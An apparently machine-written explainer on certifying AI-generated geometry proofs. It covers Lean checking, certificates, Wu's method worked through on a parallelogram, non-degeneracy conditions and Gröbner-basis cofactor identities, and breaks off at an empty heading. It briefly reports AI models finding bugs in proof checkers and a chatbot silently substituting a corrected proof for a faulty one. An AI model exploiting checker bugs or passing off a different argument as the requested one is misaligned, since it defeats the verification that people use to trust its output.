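# What symbolic geometry provers such as Wu's method can certify in AI-generated proofs

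## What does it mean to certify a mathematical proof?

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement, step by step, from assumptions that mathematicians already accept. For most of history, people checked proofs by reading them. A symbolic geometry prover is a program that takes a theorem of elementary geometry, rewrites it as polynomial equations (or as facts to which fixed rules apply), and settles it mechanically. The best-known such technique is Wu's method, named after the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-tsün.

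Certifying a proof means giving other people a way to confirm it without trusting the person or program that produced it. The need has grown since language models began to write proofs faster than anyone can read them. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports that around 45 per cent came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Three papers without such code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

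### Three questions about one proof

Suppose a language model answers a geometry problem with a page of prose, and a program then reports success. The report might bear on any of these questions:

1. Is the theorem true?
2. Does the formal statement, meaning the version that the program worked on, match the original problem?
3. Is the written argument valid, so that each step follows from what stands before it?

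A careful human reader tends to settle all of these questions together, which is probably why people treat them as one. A machine checker can easily settle some of them and leave the others open.

A formal statement can differ from the theorem it is meant to express. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false. It ranges over the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean still compiles it, since a false statement can be well formed. No proof of it could pass, so this error would be noticed. An error that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the easier statement may well have a proof, and Lean would accept it.

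The match between the formal statement and the original is the one thing that calculation alone cannot check. Pollack (1997) explained in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* that the original is informal, so somebody has to understand it.

A written argument can be wrong even when its theorem is true and the formal statement is correct. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) considered the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative for x ≥ −1. They wrote a faulty proof of this fact that factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This factorisation is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. When they asked a chatbot to write the argument as a Lean proof, it returned a correct proof that used the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean's check therefore certified the theorem but provided no evidence that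 the original argument was valid.

Sometimes the written argument is sound, but the machine has checked a different one. Proposition 6 in Book I of Euclid's *Elements* says that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. Euclid assumes that one side is longer, cuts it down to the length of the other and derives a contradiction. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this argument with a very short Lean proof that reflects the triangle across an axis and compares it with its image. The Lean proof proves the same theorem without using any of Euclid's steps, and Lean treats the two proofs as interchangeable.

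### Finding and checking

In 1876 Édouard Lucas showed by an indirect test that 2⁶⁷ − 1, which is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, must be a product of smaller whole numbers, but he could not find them. At a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in October 1903, Frank Nelson Cole silently multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on the blackboard and got 2⁶⁷ − 1. He later said that finding the two factors had taken him "three years of Sundays".

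A patient person can check Cole's factors by hand in well under an hour. The checker doesn't need to know how Cole searched for them or how many mistakes he made along the way, and the check would be the same if a language model had guessed them. Lucas was also right, but a sceptic had to learn his theory and repeat his calculation to confirm his answer.

Cole's pair of factors is a certificate, which is data that lets a simple, independent program confirm a result without repeating the search that found it. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) describes the general arrangement. A program receives an input x and returns an answer y with a certificate w, also called a witness. A second program, the checker, accepts the three only if w proves that y is the right answer for x.

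One example is the problem of deciding whether every point in a network of points and connecting lines can be coloured red or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. If the answer is yes, the colouring itself is the certificate. If the answer is no, the program can give a different kind of certificate, a closed loop with an odd number of lines. Colours have to alternate around a loop, which is impossible when the number of lines is odd.

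The case for demanding certificates came partly from a bug in LEDA, a program library. In 1991 LEDA gained a test of whether a network can be drawn in the plane without crossing lines. Two years later a researcher sent its developers a network that the program had declared undrawable, along with a drawing of it. They needed some days to find the bug. Afterwards they extended the program so that every "no" comes with one of two forbidden patterns, located inside the network. To check such an answer, a user has to understand why the patterns rule out a drawing, which is fairly easy. Only the person writing the search needs the hard theorem that every undrawable network contains one of them.

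### What one still has to trust

With a certificate, we can trust a small checking program instead of a large one, but the checker can also be wrong. Alkassar and colleagues give a one-page checker for another network problem and note that an earlier published version had left out one of its tests. They therefore proved the checker itself correct, which is feasible for a page of code but was not, at the time, feasible for the complicated programs whose answers it checks.

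General mathematics has a similar arrangement. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Because this takes so many steps, mathematicians leave it to a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (called Coq until 2025) that checks proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, every proof must pass through a small trusted component called the kernel, as *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains. Any search program or language model can be used to build the proof, since its acceptance depends only on the kernel's check.

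Someone who distrusts the kernel can store the low-level proof in full, so that an independent program can check it again later. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) describes this practice. A formal proof stored this way is itself a certificate, though often a very large one.

Pollack worked out what a sceptic must still trust after a program has checked a proof: the consistency of the logic, the checker, the compiler, operating system and hardware beneath it, and the software that displays the theorem on the screen, which people tend to forget. He worried less about faults in the compiler, operating system or hardware, since anyone can repeat the check on a different computer, than about a bug in the checker, which would be present on every computer that ran it. A person still has to read the statement, any outstanding assumptions and the definitions the statement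 depends on, but doesn't have to read the proof.

Bugs in proof checkers became a practical concern in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. Breitner reports a short spike of discoveries in Lean's kernel and other checkers, though he had not seen an AI agent exploit such a bug without being asked. The Lean community responded by writing more checkers, including some with proofs of their own correctness.

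The largest trial of that approach so far came on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code within about a day. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where number theorists had vetted it, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. Several checkers in different programming languages then went through an exported copy of the raw proof. These checks settle that the theorem is true and that its statement matches the Riemann hypothesis, without anyone having to read the 17 million lines. The communities left the separate job of explaining the proof's ideas to later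 mathematicians.

Proofs of that size exist because of autoformalisation, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 years of human work and came to some 500,000 lines, whereas in 2026 Anthropic's system produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

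### Who, or what, does the checking

There are broadly three kinds of checker for AI-generated geometry proofs. Two of them, algebraic provers for geometry and proof assistants, check formal statements rather than prose. An algebraic prover handles a narrow range of theorems well. It works on polynomials and can produce an identity that any computer algebra program can check by multiplying it out. A proof assistant can in principle handle all of mathematics, but a person or a model has to write the formal statement and proof.

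Unlike the other checkers, a model judge reads the prose itself. It is a language model that grades a written argument or judges whether a translation is faithful. It doesn't need the argument translated into a formal language. But its output is a grade, perhaps with comments, and no simple program can confirm a grade. Mao and colleagues conclude that a model's comparison of the meaning of a formal text and an informal one cannot serve as a certification. The comparison may still be useful evidence, but experiments are needed to establish how good that evidence is.

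### From figures to polynomials

Algebraic provers depend on coordinates. Give each point in a figure a pair of numbers, and many geometric relations turn into the statement that some polynomial equals zero. With A = (x₁, y₁), B = (x₂, y₂), C = (x₃, y₃) and D = (x₄, y₄), the standard translations, which Buchholtz (2010), in *Geometric theorem proving*, sets out in equivalent form, are these:

| Relation | Equation |
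|---|---|
| A, B and C lie on one line | (x₁ − x₂)(y₂ − y₃) − (y₁ − y₂)(x₂ − x₃) = 0 |
| AB is parallel to CD | (x₁ − x₂)(y₃ − y₄) − (y₁ − y₂)(x₃ − x₄) = 0 |
| AB is perpendicular to CD | (x₁ − x₂)(x₃ − x₄) + (y₁ − y₂)(y₃ − y₄) = 0 |
| AB and CD are equally long | (x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² − (x₃ − x₄)² − (y₃ − y₄)² = 0 |

The equation for points on one line sets the slopes of AB and BC equal, with the fractions multiplied out so that it also works for vertical lines. For A = (0, 0), B = (1, 2) and C = (3, 6), it gives 4 − 4 = 0. The equation for equal lengths uses Pythagoras's theorem to find the square of each length, then sets the squares equal to avoid square roots.

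Translating geometry into algebra lets us certify, for example, that the diagonals of a rhombus, a four-sided figure with all its sides equal, cross at right angles. If A is at (0, 0), B at (b, 0) and D at (x, y), then the remaining corner C is at (b + x, y), because opposite sides of a rhombus are parallel and equal. The assumption that AD is as long as AB becomes x² + y² − b² = 0. The conclusion that AC is perpendicular to BD becomes (b + x)(x − b) + y² = 0. The left side of this equation expands to x² + y² − b², the same polynomial as in the assumption. This one line of school algebra certifies that the conclusion holds whenever the assumption does.

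Most theorems have several hypothesis polynomials, which are all zero exactly when the assumptions hold, and the conclusion is seldom one of them. The prover has to find how to combine them to prove the conclusion, and that search may be long. Checking the combination takes only multiplication and addition.

The equations allow some figures that the original wording excludes. For example, the polynomial for parallel lines also vanishes when C and D are the same point, in which case there is no line CD. A theorem that holds for every proper figure may fail for a degenerate one like this, so provers add non-degeneracy conditions, which are assumptions that exclude such figures. Equations alone also cannot express that B lies between A and C, which requires an inequality.

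### A short history

Around 1930, before there were computers to run it, the logician Alfred Tarski found a procedure that can in principle decide every statement of elementary geometry. He published it in 1948, but it takes too much computation to be practical for most theorems of interest. Herbert Gelernter's 1959 program at IBM worked backwards from the conclusion using rules like those in a school textbook, and it used a diagram to discard intermediate goals that were plainly false. Wu came to the subject from topology. In the 1970s he was studying ancient Chinese mathematics, which he regarded as systematic and practical, in contrast to the axiomatic Greek tradition. In the winter of 1976–77 he discovered that repeated polynomial division is enough to prove a large class of theorems, those that need only equations, and he worked his first examples by hand.

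## How does Wu's method decide a geometry theorem?

Wu's method rearranges the hypothesis polynomials of a theorem so that each one determines a single new coordinate, then divides the conclusion polynomial by them one after another. If the final remainder is zero, the theorem is true for every figure in which certain quantities, identified during the calculation, are not zero.

The theorem that the diagonals of a parallelogram bisect each other is small enough to prove this way by hand.

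### Choosing the coordinates

In parallelogram ABCD, the diagonals AC and BD meet at N. We can place A, B and C almost anywhere, but their positions then determine D and N. The coordinates of A, B and C are therefore free, usually written u₁, u₂ and so on, while those of D and N are dependent, written x₁, x₂ and so on.

A point that can slide along a given line has one free and one dependent coordinate. Marić, Petrović and colleagues (2012) point out in *Formalization and Implementation of Algebraic Methods in Geometry* that a program has to choose carefully which coordinate is free. For example, if the line is parallel to the x-axis, it fixes the point's y-coordinate, so the y-coordinate cannot be free.

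Moving or turning a figure doesn't change which lines are parallel or which lengths are equal. We can therefore put A at the origin and B on the x-axis, which saves three variables:

A = (0, 0), B = (u₁, 0), C = (u₂, u₃), D = (x₂, x₁), N = (x₄, x₃)

The assumptions become four polynomials, each of which has to equal zero:

| Assumption | Hypothesis polynomial |
|---|---|
| AB is parallel to DC | h₁ = x₁ − u₃ |
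| AD is parallel to BC | h₂ = x₁(u₂ − u₁) − x₂u₃ |
| N lies on BD | h₃ = x₁(x₄ − u₁) − (x₂ − u₁)x₃ |
| N lies on AC | h₄ = x₄u₃ − x₃u₂ |

The first assumption gives u₁(x₁ − u₃) = 0. Dividing by u₁ to get h₁ is valid only if u₁ is not zero, which means A and B are different points.

Since N lies on the line AC, it is the midpoint of AC if it is equally far from A and C. Setting the two squared distances equal and cancelling the squares of x₃ and x₄ gives the conclusion g = 0, where

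g = 2u₂x₄ + 2u₃x₃ − u₂² − u₃².

The other half of the theorem, that N is also the midpoint of BD, has its own conclusion polynomial, which the method handles in the same way.

The variables also need an order, which here is u₁, u₂, u₃, x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ from lowest to highest, so that D comes before N, as it does when one draws the figure. A polynomial's main variable is the highest variable that occurs in it, and its initial is the coefficient of the highest power of that variable. In h₄, for example, the main variable is x₄ and the initial is u₃.

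### Making the hypotheses triangular

The next step is to turn the hypotheses into a triangular set, a list of polynomials in which each one introduces a new highest variable, called its main variable. We can then find the figure's coordinates in order, using the first polynomial to determine x₁, the second to determine x₂ from x₁, and so on. In the parallelogram, h₁ and h₂ already fit this pattern. But h₃ and h₄ both have x₄ as their main variable, and no polynomial has x₃ as its main variable, so we need to combine h₃ and h₄ to eliminate x₄.

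Ordinary division of polynomials would do this, but it creates fractions such as 1/u₃, which are awkward to handle and meaningless when u₃ is zero. Pseudo-division avoids them. To pseudo-divide a polynomial g by a polynomial f, look at the main variable of f. As long as the degree of g in that variable is at least as high as the degree of f, multiply g by the initial of f, then subtract the multiple of f that cancels the leading term. The degree falls every time, so the process stops. Xiao, Shen and colleagues, in *Formalizing the Wu-Ritt Characteristic Set Method in Lean 4*, state the result as the pseudo-remainder formula:

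Iˢ · g = q · f + r

Here I is the initial of f, s is the number of multiplications by I, q is the quotient, and r is the pseudo-remainder, which has lower degree than f in the main variable. For example, ordinary division of x² by ux − 1, with x as the main variable, leaves the remainder 1/u². Pseudo-division multiplies by u twice and gives u²x² = (ux + 1)(ux − 1) + 1, with remainder 1 and no fractions.

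For the parallelogram, pseudo-dividing h₃ by h₄ takes one step:

u₃h₃ − x₁h₄ = (x₁u₂ − x₂u₃ + u₁u₃)x₃ − u₁u₃x₁

The variable x₄ is gone, and x₃ is now the highest. The initial, in brackets, looks complicated, but the earlier hypotheses simplify it. Since h₂ = 0, we can replace x₂u₃ by x₁(u₂ − u₁), which turns the initial into u₁x₁ + u₁u₃. Since h₁ = 0, we can then replace x₁ by u₃, and the initial becomes 2u₁u₃. Making the same replacement in the last term gives

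f₃ = 2u₁u₃x₃ − u₁u₃².

The triangular set consists of h₁, h₂, f₃ and h₄, with main variables x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄. Its initials are 1, −u₃, 2u₁u₃ and u₃.

Larger systems may need several rounds of this. The general algorithm picks a triangular list of the lowest possible rank from the hypotheses, where rank depends first on the main variables and then on their degrees. It pseudo-divides all the other polynomials by this list, adds any non-zero remainders to the hypotheses, and starts again. Each new remainder makes a list of lower rank available. Xiao and colleagues prove that the rank cannot keep falling forever, so the algorithm eventually reaches a round in which every remainder is zero.

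The final list of polynomials is a characteristic set of the hypotheses. Pseudo-dividing any hypothesis polynomial by this set leaves a remainder of zero, and every solution of the hypotheses is also a solution of the set. The method is also called the Wu–Ritt method because it builds on the theory of the American mathematician Joseph Ritt.

### Dividing the conclusion

The prover now pseudo-divides the conclusion by the triangular set, starting with the last polynomial and working back to the first. This removes the dependent coordinates in the reverse of the order in which the construction introduced them. For a triangular set f₁, …, fₖ with initials I₁, …, Iₖ, the pseudo-remainder formula becomes

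I₁^e₁ · … · Iₖ^eₖ · g = q₁f₁ + … + qₖfₖ + r,

where the exponents e₁, …, eₖ count how often the prover multiplied by each initial.

In the example, the division by h₄ removes x₄ from the conclusion:

u₃g − 2u₂h₄ = (u₂² + u₃²)(2x₃ − u₃)

Dividing this result by f₃ removes x₃:

2u₁u₃ · (u₂² + u₃²)(2x₃ − u₃) − 2(u₂² + u₃²) · f₃ = 0

All the terms cancel, so nothing is left to divide by h₂ and h₁, and the final remainder is the zero polynomial. It is therefore zero for all values of the free coordinates. Checking that g = 0 for a few thousand parallelograms would give much weaker evidence.

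In any figure that satisfies the assumptions, all the polynomials of the triangular set are zero. If the remainder is also zero, the whole right side of the formula is zero. The left side is a product of initials times g, so if none of the initials is zero, g must be zero and the theorem holds for that figure. The same calculation, written as one identity, can serve as a certificate.

### Where the non-degeneracy conditions come from

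The initials that matter in the parallelogram are u₃ and 2u₁u₃, so the proof is valid whenever u₁u₃ ≠ 0. The base AB has length |u₁| and the height is |u₃|, so the parallelogram's area is |u₁u₃|. The condition therefore excludes figures in which A and B coincide or C lies on the line AB.

The theorem fails for some of those figures. Let A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0), C = (3, 0) and D = (2, 0), so the parallelogram collapses into a line segment. Both diagonals then lie on the x-axis, and every point of that axis counts as their intersection. If we choose N = A, all four hypothesis polynomials are zero, but N is at distance 0 from A and distance 3 from C.

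The conditions are sufficient for the proof, but they may exclude more than necessary. Marić and colleagues illustrate this with the theorem that the three altitudes of a triangle meet in one point. Let the vertices be A = (0, 0), B = (0, u₁) and C = (u₂, u₃), and let the altitudes from A and B meet at H = (x₁, x₂). The assumptions are

(u₃ − u₁)x₂ + u₂x₁ = 0 and u₃x₂ + u₂x₁ − u₃u₁ = 0,

and the conclusion, that H also lies on the altitude from C, is x₂ − u₃ = 0. Wu's method proves it under the conditions u₁ ≠ 0, u₂ ≠ 0 and u₁ ≠ u₃. The last of these excludes every triangle with a right angle at B. But subtracting the first assumption from the second gives u₁(x₂ − u₃) = 0, so the only condition the equations really need is u₁ ≠ 0. The other two come from the route that the elimination happened to take.

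Their second example is Simson's theorem. If you draw perpendiculars to the three sides of a triangle from a point on the circle through its corners, the feet of the perpendiculars lie on one line. Here too the method produces a condition that rules out a right angle at B, although the theorem is true for such triangles. A separate run with the right angle built into the construction proves the missing case. The excluded cases are often "geometrically insignificant", as *Quantum automated theorem proving* (2026) describes them, but the right-angle case shows that some are not, so somebody has to translate the conditions back into geometry and check.

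A zero remainder proves nothing if the assumptions force one of the initials to be zero, because the formula then reduces to zero times g equals zero, which is true of any conclusion. Wang, in *On Wu's Method for Proving Constructive Geometric Theorems*, therefore treats a further check as indispensable. The prover tests each initial, by the same method, to see whether the assumptions force it to be zero. If they do, either the assumptions contradict each other or the choice of free and dependent coordinates was bad. The parallelogram passes this check because u₁ and u₃ are free and can take any values.

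### What happens to the excluded figures

The well-ordering principle describes exactly what the triangular set has captured and what it has left out. Write Zero(P) for the set of all solutions of a system of polynomials P. Let C be a characteristic set of P, and write Zero(C/I) for the solutions of C at which none of its initials is zero. The principle, as Xiao and colleagues state it, is that

Zero(P) = Zero(C/I) ∪ Zero(P, I₁) ∪ … ∪ Zero(P, Iₖ),

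where Zero(P, I₁) contains the solutions of P at which the initial I₁ is also zero. Every figure that satisfies the assumptions is therefore either one that the triangular set describes properly or one at which some initial vanishes. For the parallelogram, the first part consists of the figures with non-zero area and the rest are the collapsed ones.

Each leftover part is again a system of polynomial equations, so we can find a characteristic set for it too, and repeat this for whatever it leaves out. The rank falls each time, so this also comes to an end. The result is the zero decomposition theorem. For every system P there are finitely many triangular sets C₁, …, Cₘ such that

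Zero(P) = Zero(C₁/I₁) ∪ … ∪ Zero(Cₘ/Iₘ),

where Iⱼ now stands for all the initials of Cⱼ together. Every polynomial of P has pseudo-remainder zero with respect to each of the sets.

Xiao and colleagues work through the example of finding where the circle x² + y² = 1 meets the two axes, which together have the equation xy = 0. With y as the higher variable, pseudo-dividing the circle's polynomial by xy gives x(x² + y² − 1) − y · xy = x³ − x, so x³ − x and xy form a triangular set. The initial of xy is x. Where x is not zero, the equations give y = 0 and x² = 1, so the solutions are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Where x is zero, the circle's equation gives y² = 1, so the solutions are (0, 1) and (0, −1). A prover that stopped after the first triangular set and required x ≠ 0 would miss two of the four solutions.

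In geometry, it is often reasonable to leave degenerate cases unexamined. In a 1984 paper reprinted in *Selected Works of Wen-Tsun Wu* (2008), Wu took the view that they generally deserve no further attention. To check a particular degenerate case, one can add the equation that defines it to the assumptions and run the method again, much as Marić and colleagues did with the right angle in Simson's theorem.

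### When the remainder is not zero

A non-zero remainder does not necessarily disprove a theorem. Suppose a circle with centre (0, u₁) passes through the origin A, so that the x-axis is its tangent at A. Let P = (x₁, 0) be a point on both the tangent and the circle. The assumption is x₁² + u₁² = u₁², or x₁² = 0. The conclusion that P is the same point as A is x₁ = 0, which follows from the assumption. But x₁ has a lower degree than x₁², so the pseudo-remainder is x₁ itself, which is not the zero polynomial.

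The problem is that x₁² factors as x₁ times x₁. If we replace x₁² with x₁, the remainder becomes zero.

More often, the factors are different and correspond to different figures. Let a circle with centre (u₁, u₂) pass through the origin A, and let P = (x₁, 0) be a point where the circle meets the x-axis. This hypothesis simplifies to x₁² − 2u₁x₁ = 0. The theorem to prove is that the perpendicular from the centre bisects the chord AP, which in these coordinates is x₁ − 2u₁ = 0. Again the remainder is not zero. The hypothesis factorises as x₁(x₁ − 2u₁). If x₁ − 2u₁ = 0, then P is the other end of the chord and the theorem is true. If x₁ = 0, then P is A itself, there is no chord, and the conclusion is generally false.

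A triangular set is irreducible if none of its polynomials factorises, even when we use the polynomials before it. For example, the set consisting of x₁² − u₁ and x₂² − u₁ is reducible. Neither polynomial factorises on its own, but the first lets us replace u₁ with x₁², and the second then becomes (x₂ − x₁)(x₂ + x₁).

Wu proved that if the remainder is zero, the theorem holds under its non-degeneracy conditions, whether or not the triangular set is irreducible. A non-zero remainder refutes the theorem under those conditions only if the set is irreducible, and even then the theorem may fail only for complex values of the coordinates.

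Testing for irreducibility means factorising polynomials, which Wu considered too slow to do for every theorem. He also expected people to try mostly to prove true statements. His practical procedure therefore divides first and factorises only if necessary. It keeps a list of polynomial systems to examine, initially just the hypotheses. For each system, it finds a triangular set and divides the conclusion by it. If the remainder is zero, the procedure moves on to the next system. Otherwise, it tests whether the triangular set is irreducible. If it is, the procedure stops and reports that the theorem is not true under the conditions collected so far. If the set is reducible, the procedure splits it into smaller systems, one for each factor and some for vanishing initials, and adds these to the list.

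Some of the smaller systems have fewer free coordinates than the original problem. These are the degenerate cases, and the procedure excludes them by adding a condition. It always stops with one of three results: the assumptions contradict each other, the theorem is true under the listed conditions, or it is not true under them.

In the chord example, this procedure separates the case P = A from the intended one but cannot determine which the user meant, so the user has to add the condition that P and A are different. A condition like this repairs the statement more than it excludes a collapsed figure. *Automated Generation of Geometric Theorems from Images of Diagrams* (2014), which applies Wu's method to conjectures that a program extracts from pictures, notes that some of the conditions the method produces serve only to turn a partly true statement into a theorem, and that others are unnecessary.

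Another solution is to describe the figure differently. Wang does this for the secant theorem, which concerns two lines that start from one point and each cut a circle twice. He takes one of the points where a line cuts the circle and defines the other as its mirror image across the perpendicular from the centre to the line. The equations for the mirror image are linear and have only one solution, so a prover can't use the first point in place of the second.

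If a factor of a non-zero remainder has a geometric meaning, Wang adds the condition that the factor is zero to the assumptions, which gives a new theorem. He found several theorems by this and other methods, although most turned out to be in older books and papers.

### Why the polynomials grow

Every step of pseudo-division multiplies the current polynomial by an initial and subtracts a multiple of another polynomial. If the current polynomial has 100 terms and the initial has three, the product can have 300 terms before anything cancels. The next step starts from that larger polynomial. In the parallelogram example, the initial of f₃ has a single term only because we simplified it first.

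Wu recorded how many terms the conclusion had after each division. For Pappus's theorem, which says that three particular intersection points lie on one line, the numbers were 6, 8, 12, 16, 18, 16 and 0. Morley's theorem, which concerns the lines that divide a triangle's angles into three equal parts, was much harder. These lines form 27 triangles by Wu's count, and 18 of them are equilateral. The problem has 18 hypothesis polynomials. Its conclusion started with four terms but grew to 1,960 during the division.

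Computers of the time could barely hold such polynomials, so Wu wrote each one as a sum of powers of its main variable and reduced the coefficients separately. If every coefficient has remainder zero, the whole polynomial does too. In the proof of Morley's theorem, all 28 of these smaller remainders were zero. Wang later needed about 14 hours on an IBM mainframe for a theorem with 30 hypothesis polynomials in 36 variables, where the largest intermediate polynomial had 10,980 terms.

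A good choice of coordinates can avoid much of this. Marić and colleagues give the example of the theorem that the line joining the midpoints of two sides of a triangle is parallel to the third side. With all three corners in general position, the conclusion is an equation between two products of differences. With one end of the third side at the origin and the other on the x-axis, one of the products is zero, and the conclusion reduces to the two midpoints having the same y-coordinate.

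The order of the variables also affects how much computation is needed. In the parallelogram, we put the coordinates of D before those of N, and only h₃ and h₄ had the same main variable, so one elimination made the system triangular. If we instead use the order x₃, x₄, x₂, x₁, with N before D, then h₁, h₂ and h₃ all have x₁ as their main variable. Removing x₁ from h₂ and h₃ leaves two polynomials with main variable x₂, and removing x₂ from one of those produces a second polynomial with main variable x₄. A fourth elimination then makes the system triangular. Both orders lead to a proof here, but in a problem with 30 polynomials the difference could decide whether the computer finishes. Wu found that if the variables follow the order of the construction, the hypotheses of an ordinary geometry theorem are usually triangular, or nearly so, without any computation.

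Faster hardware helps only up to a point, and some researchers have begun to try quantum computers. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Proving olympiad geometry theorems on a superconducting quantum processor*, used four successive pseudo-divisions to prove that the diagonals of a square are perpendicular. The first division only had to remove one term from a three-term polynomial, and it took 21 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In theory, a quantum version of Wu's method needs only about the square root of the usual number of steps on large problems, but the experiment was much too small to show this advantage.

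### Chou's 512 theorems

In the 1980s, Shang-Ching Chou at the University of Texas at Austin showed that Wu's method works on a large scale. He wrote a prover based on the method and used it to prove 512 theorems, including nearly all the well-known theorems of elementary geometry that need only equations. By contrast, according to Wang, nobody had proved a single theorem of geometric interest with Tarski's procedure.

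Chou's collection is strong evidence that Wu's method can reach a zero remainder for most classical theorems of this type, even on 1980s computers. It is weaker evidence of how the method handles false or badly stated conjectures, since almost everything in it was already known to be true. A conjecture that may be false requires the slower work of factorising and splitting.

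## What certificate does an algebraic prover leave, and who can check it?

Wu's method succeeds when its divisions end in a remainder of zero. A user who sees only the answer "true" has to trust the whole calculation or repeat it with another program. But if the program keeps the quotients from those divisions, they combine into one equation that relates the conclusion to the hypotheses, and anyone can check that equation by multiplying it out.

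For the parallelogram theorem, with the polynomials from the previous section and S = u₂² + u₃², the equation is

u₁u₃²g = (2u₁u₂u₃ − Sx₁)h₄ + Su₃h₃ − Sx₃h₂ − Su₁(x₃ − u₃)h₁.

This is a cofactor identity, an equation in which the conclusion polynomial, times a factor that must not be zero, equals a sum of multiples of the hypothesis polynomials. The multipliers, such as Su₃ in front of h₃, are the cofactors. The identity proves the theorem for the same reason as the pseudo-remainder formula, and under the same condition, u₁u₃ ≠ 0. But the argument doesn't depend on Wu's method, the order of the variables or the program that found the cofactors.

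### Testing the certificate with numbers

The identity holds for all values of the variables, including values that don't describe a parallelogram. Such values test the identity better, because both sides are zero for a real parallelogram. For u₁ = 1, u₂ = 2, u₃ = 1, x₁ = 3, x₂ = 2, x₃ = 2 and x₄ = 5, we get S = 5, h₁ = 2, h₂ = 1, h₃ = 10, h₄ = 1 and g = 19. The left side is 19, and the four terms on the right are −11, 50, −10 and −10, which add up to 19. If Sx₃h₂ mistakenly had a plus sign in front of it, the right side would be 39.

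The two sides of a wrong identity could agree at one set of numbers by luck, so a checking program compares the polynomials themselves. If we treat S as a single letter, the right side multiplies out to 15 terms. Ten of them cancel in pairs, and the other five add up to u₁u₃²g.

### Why such an identity exists

Hilbert's Nullstellensatz, a basic theorem of algebra, guarantees certificates of this kind for a large class of theorems. In one form, it concerns polynomials p₁, …, pₖ that are never all zero at the same point, even when the variables may take complex values. For any such list there are polynomials q₁, …, qₖ with

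q₁p₁ + … + qₖpₖ = 1.

To apply this to geometry, suppose that the hypotheses h₁, …, hₖ and the non-degeneracy condition d ≠ 0 together imply g = 0. A counterexample would be a point where the hypotheses are zero but d and g are not. "Not zero" isn't an equation, so we need one more variable. A number is non-zero exactly when we can multiply it by some z to get 1. A counterexample is therefore a solution of h₁ = 0, …, hₖ = 0 and 1 − zdg = 0. If the theorem is true over the complex numbers, this system has no solution, and the Nullstellensatz gives

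1 = a₁h₁ + … + aₖhₖ + b(1 − zdg).

The equation holds whatever z is, so we can substitute 1/(dg) for z. The last term disappears. The others may now contain fractions, but multiplying everything by a high enough power of dg removes them and leaves

(dg)ʳ = q₁h₁ + … + qₖhₖ,

which no longer mentions z. Whenever the hypotheses are zero and d is not, this equation forces g to be zero.

The power r is sometimes necessary. *Connecting Gröbner Bases Programs with Coq to do Proofs in Algebra, Geometry* (Pottier, 2008) gives the example of proving x + y = 0 from x² + xy = 0 and y² + xy = 0. Every term in the hypotheses has degree two, so no combination of them can equal x + y. But the two hypotheses add up to (x + y)² = 0, and a number whose square is zero is itself zero. *Proof Certificates for Algebra and their Application to Automatic Geometry Theorem Proving* (Grégoire, Pottier and Théry, 2008)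 reports that the first power of g is nearly always enough in practice.

The factor on the left may also be simpler than the conditions Wu's method produces. For the altitude theorem, the subtraction that gave u₁(x₂ − u₃) is already a cofactor identity. Its cofactors are −1 and 1, and its only condition is u₁ ≠ 0.

Complex numbers are needed only to guarantee that a certificate exists. Harrison points out in *Complex quantifier elimination in HOL* that a certificate, once found, is equally valid for real coordinates.

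### How a Gröbner basis computation finds the cofactors

The Nullstellensatz doesn't give a method for finding the cofactors. A prover can find them by keeping the quotients from Wu's method, or by computing a Gröbner basis with an algorithm that Bruno Buchberger published in his 1965 thesis.

Buchberger's algorithm treats each hypothesis as a rewriting rule. If x² + 1 = 0, for example, we can replace x² by −1 wherever it occurs. The program fixes an order on the terms and always rewrites the highest term of a hypothesis using the lower ones. Each replacement subtracts a multiple of the hypothesis, and the program records that multiple.

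Grégoire and colleagues work through the problem of deriving x³ − y = 0 from p₁ = x² + 1 and p₂ = xy − 1:

1. Rewriting x² in the conclusion gives (x³ − y) − x·p₁ = −x − y. Neither rule applies to this, so the division is stuck.
2. The two rules can both rewrite x²y, but with different results. The first gives −y and the second gives x. These must be equal whenever the hypotheses hold, so x + y is zero. In polynomials, y·p₁ − x·p₂ = x + y. The program adds this as a new rule, p₃.
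3. The new rule removes what was left, since (−x − y) + p₃ = 0.

Working back through the record gives x³ − y = (x − y)p₁ + x·p₂, which is the certificate.

The full algorithm repeats the second step for every pair of rules until no pair gives anything new. The finished list of rules is a Gröbner basis. Dividing a polynomial by this basis leaves a remainder of zero exactly when the polynomial is a combination of the original hypotheses. The algorithm always terminates, though it can take a very long time.

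A prover that needs only one certificate can often stop long before it completes the full basis, as in the example, where that basis would also contain y² + 1. Pottier tests the conclusion after every new rule and reports that this sometimes made the search 1,000 times faster.

Grégoire and colleagues find the factor on the left side of the identity by letting the program divide by expressions in the free coordinates as if they were non-zero numbers. Clearing the fractions at the end gives the factor, and requiring the factor to be non-zero gives the conditions.

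### Letting a proof assistant check an untrusted program

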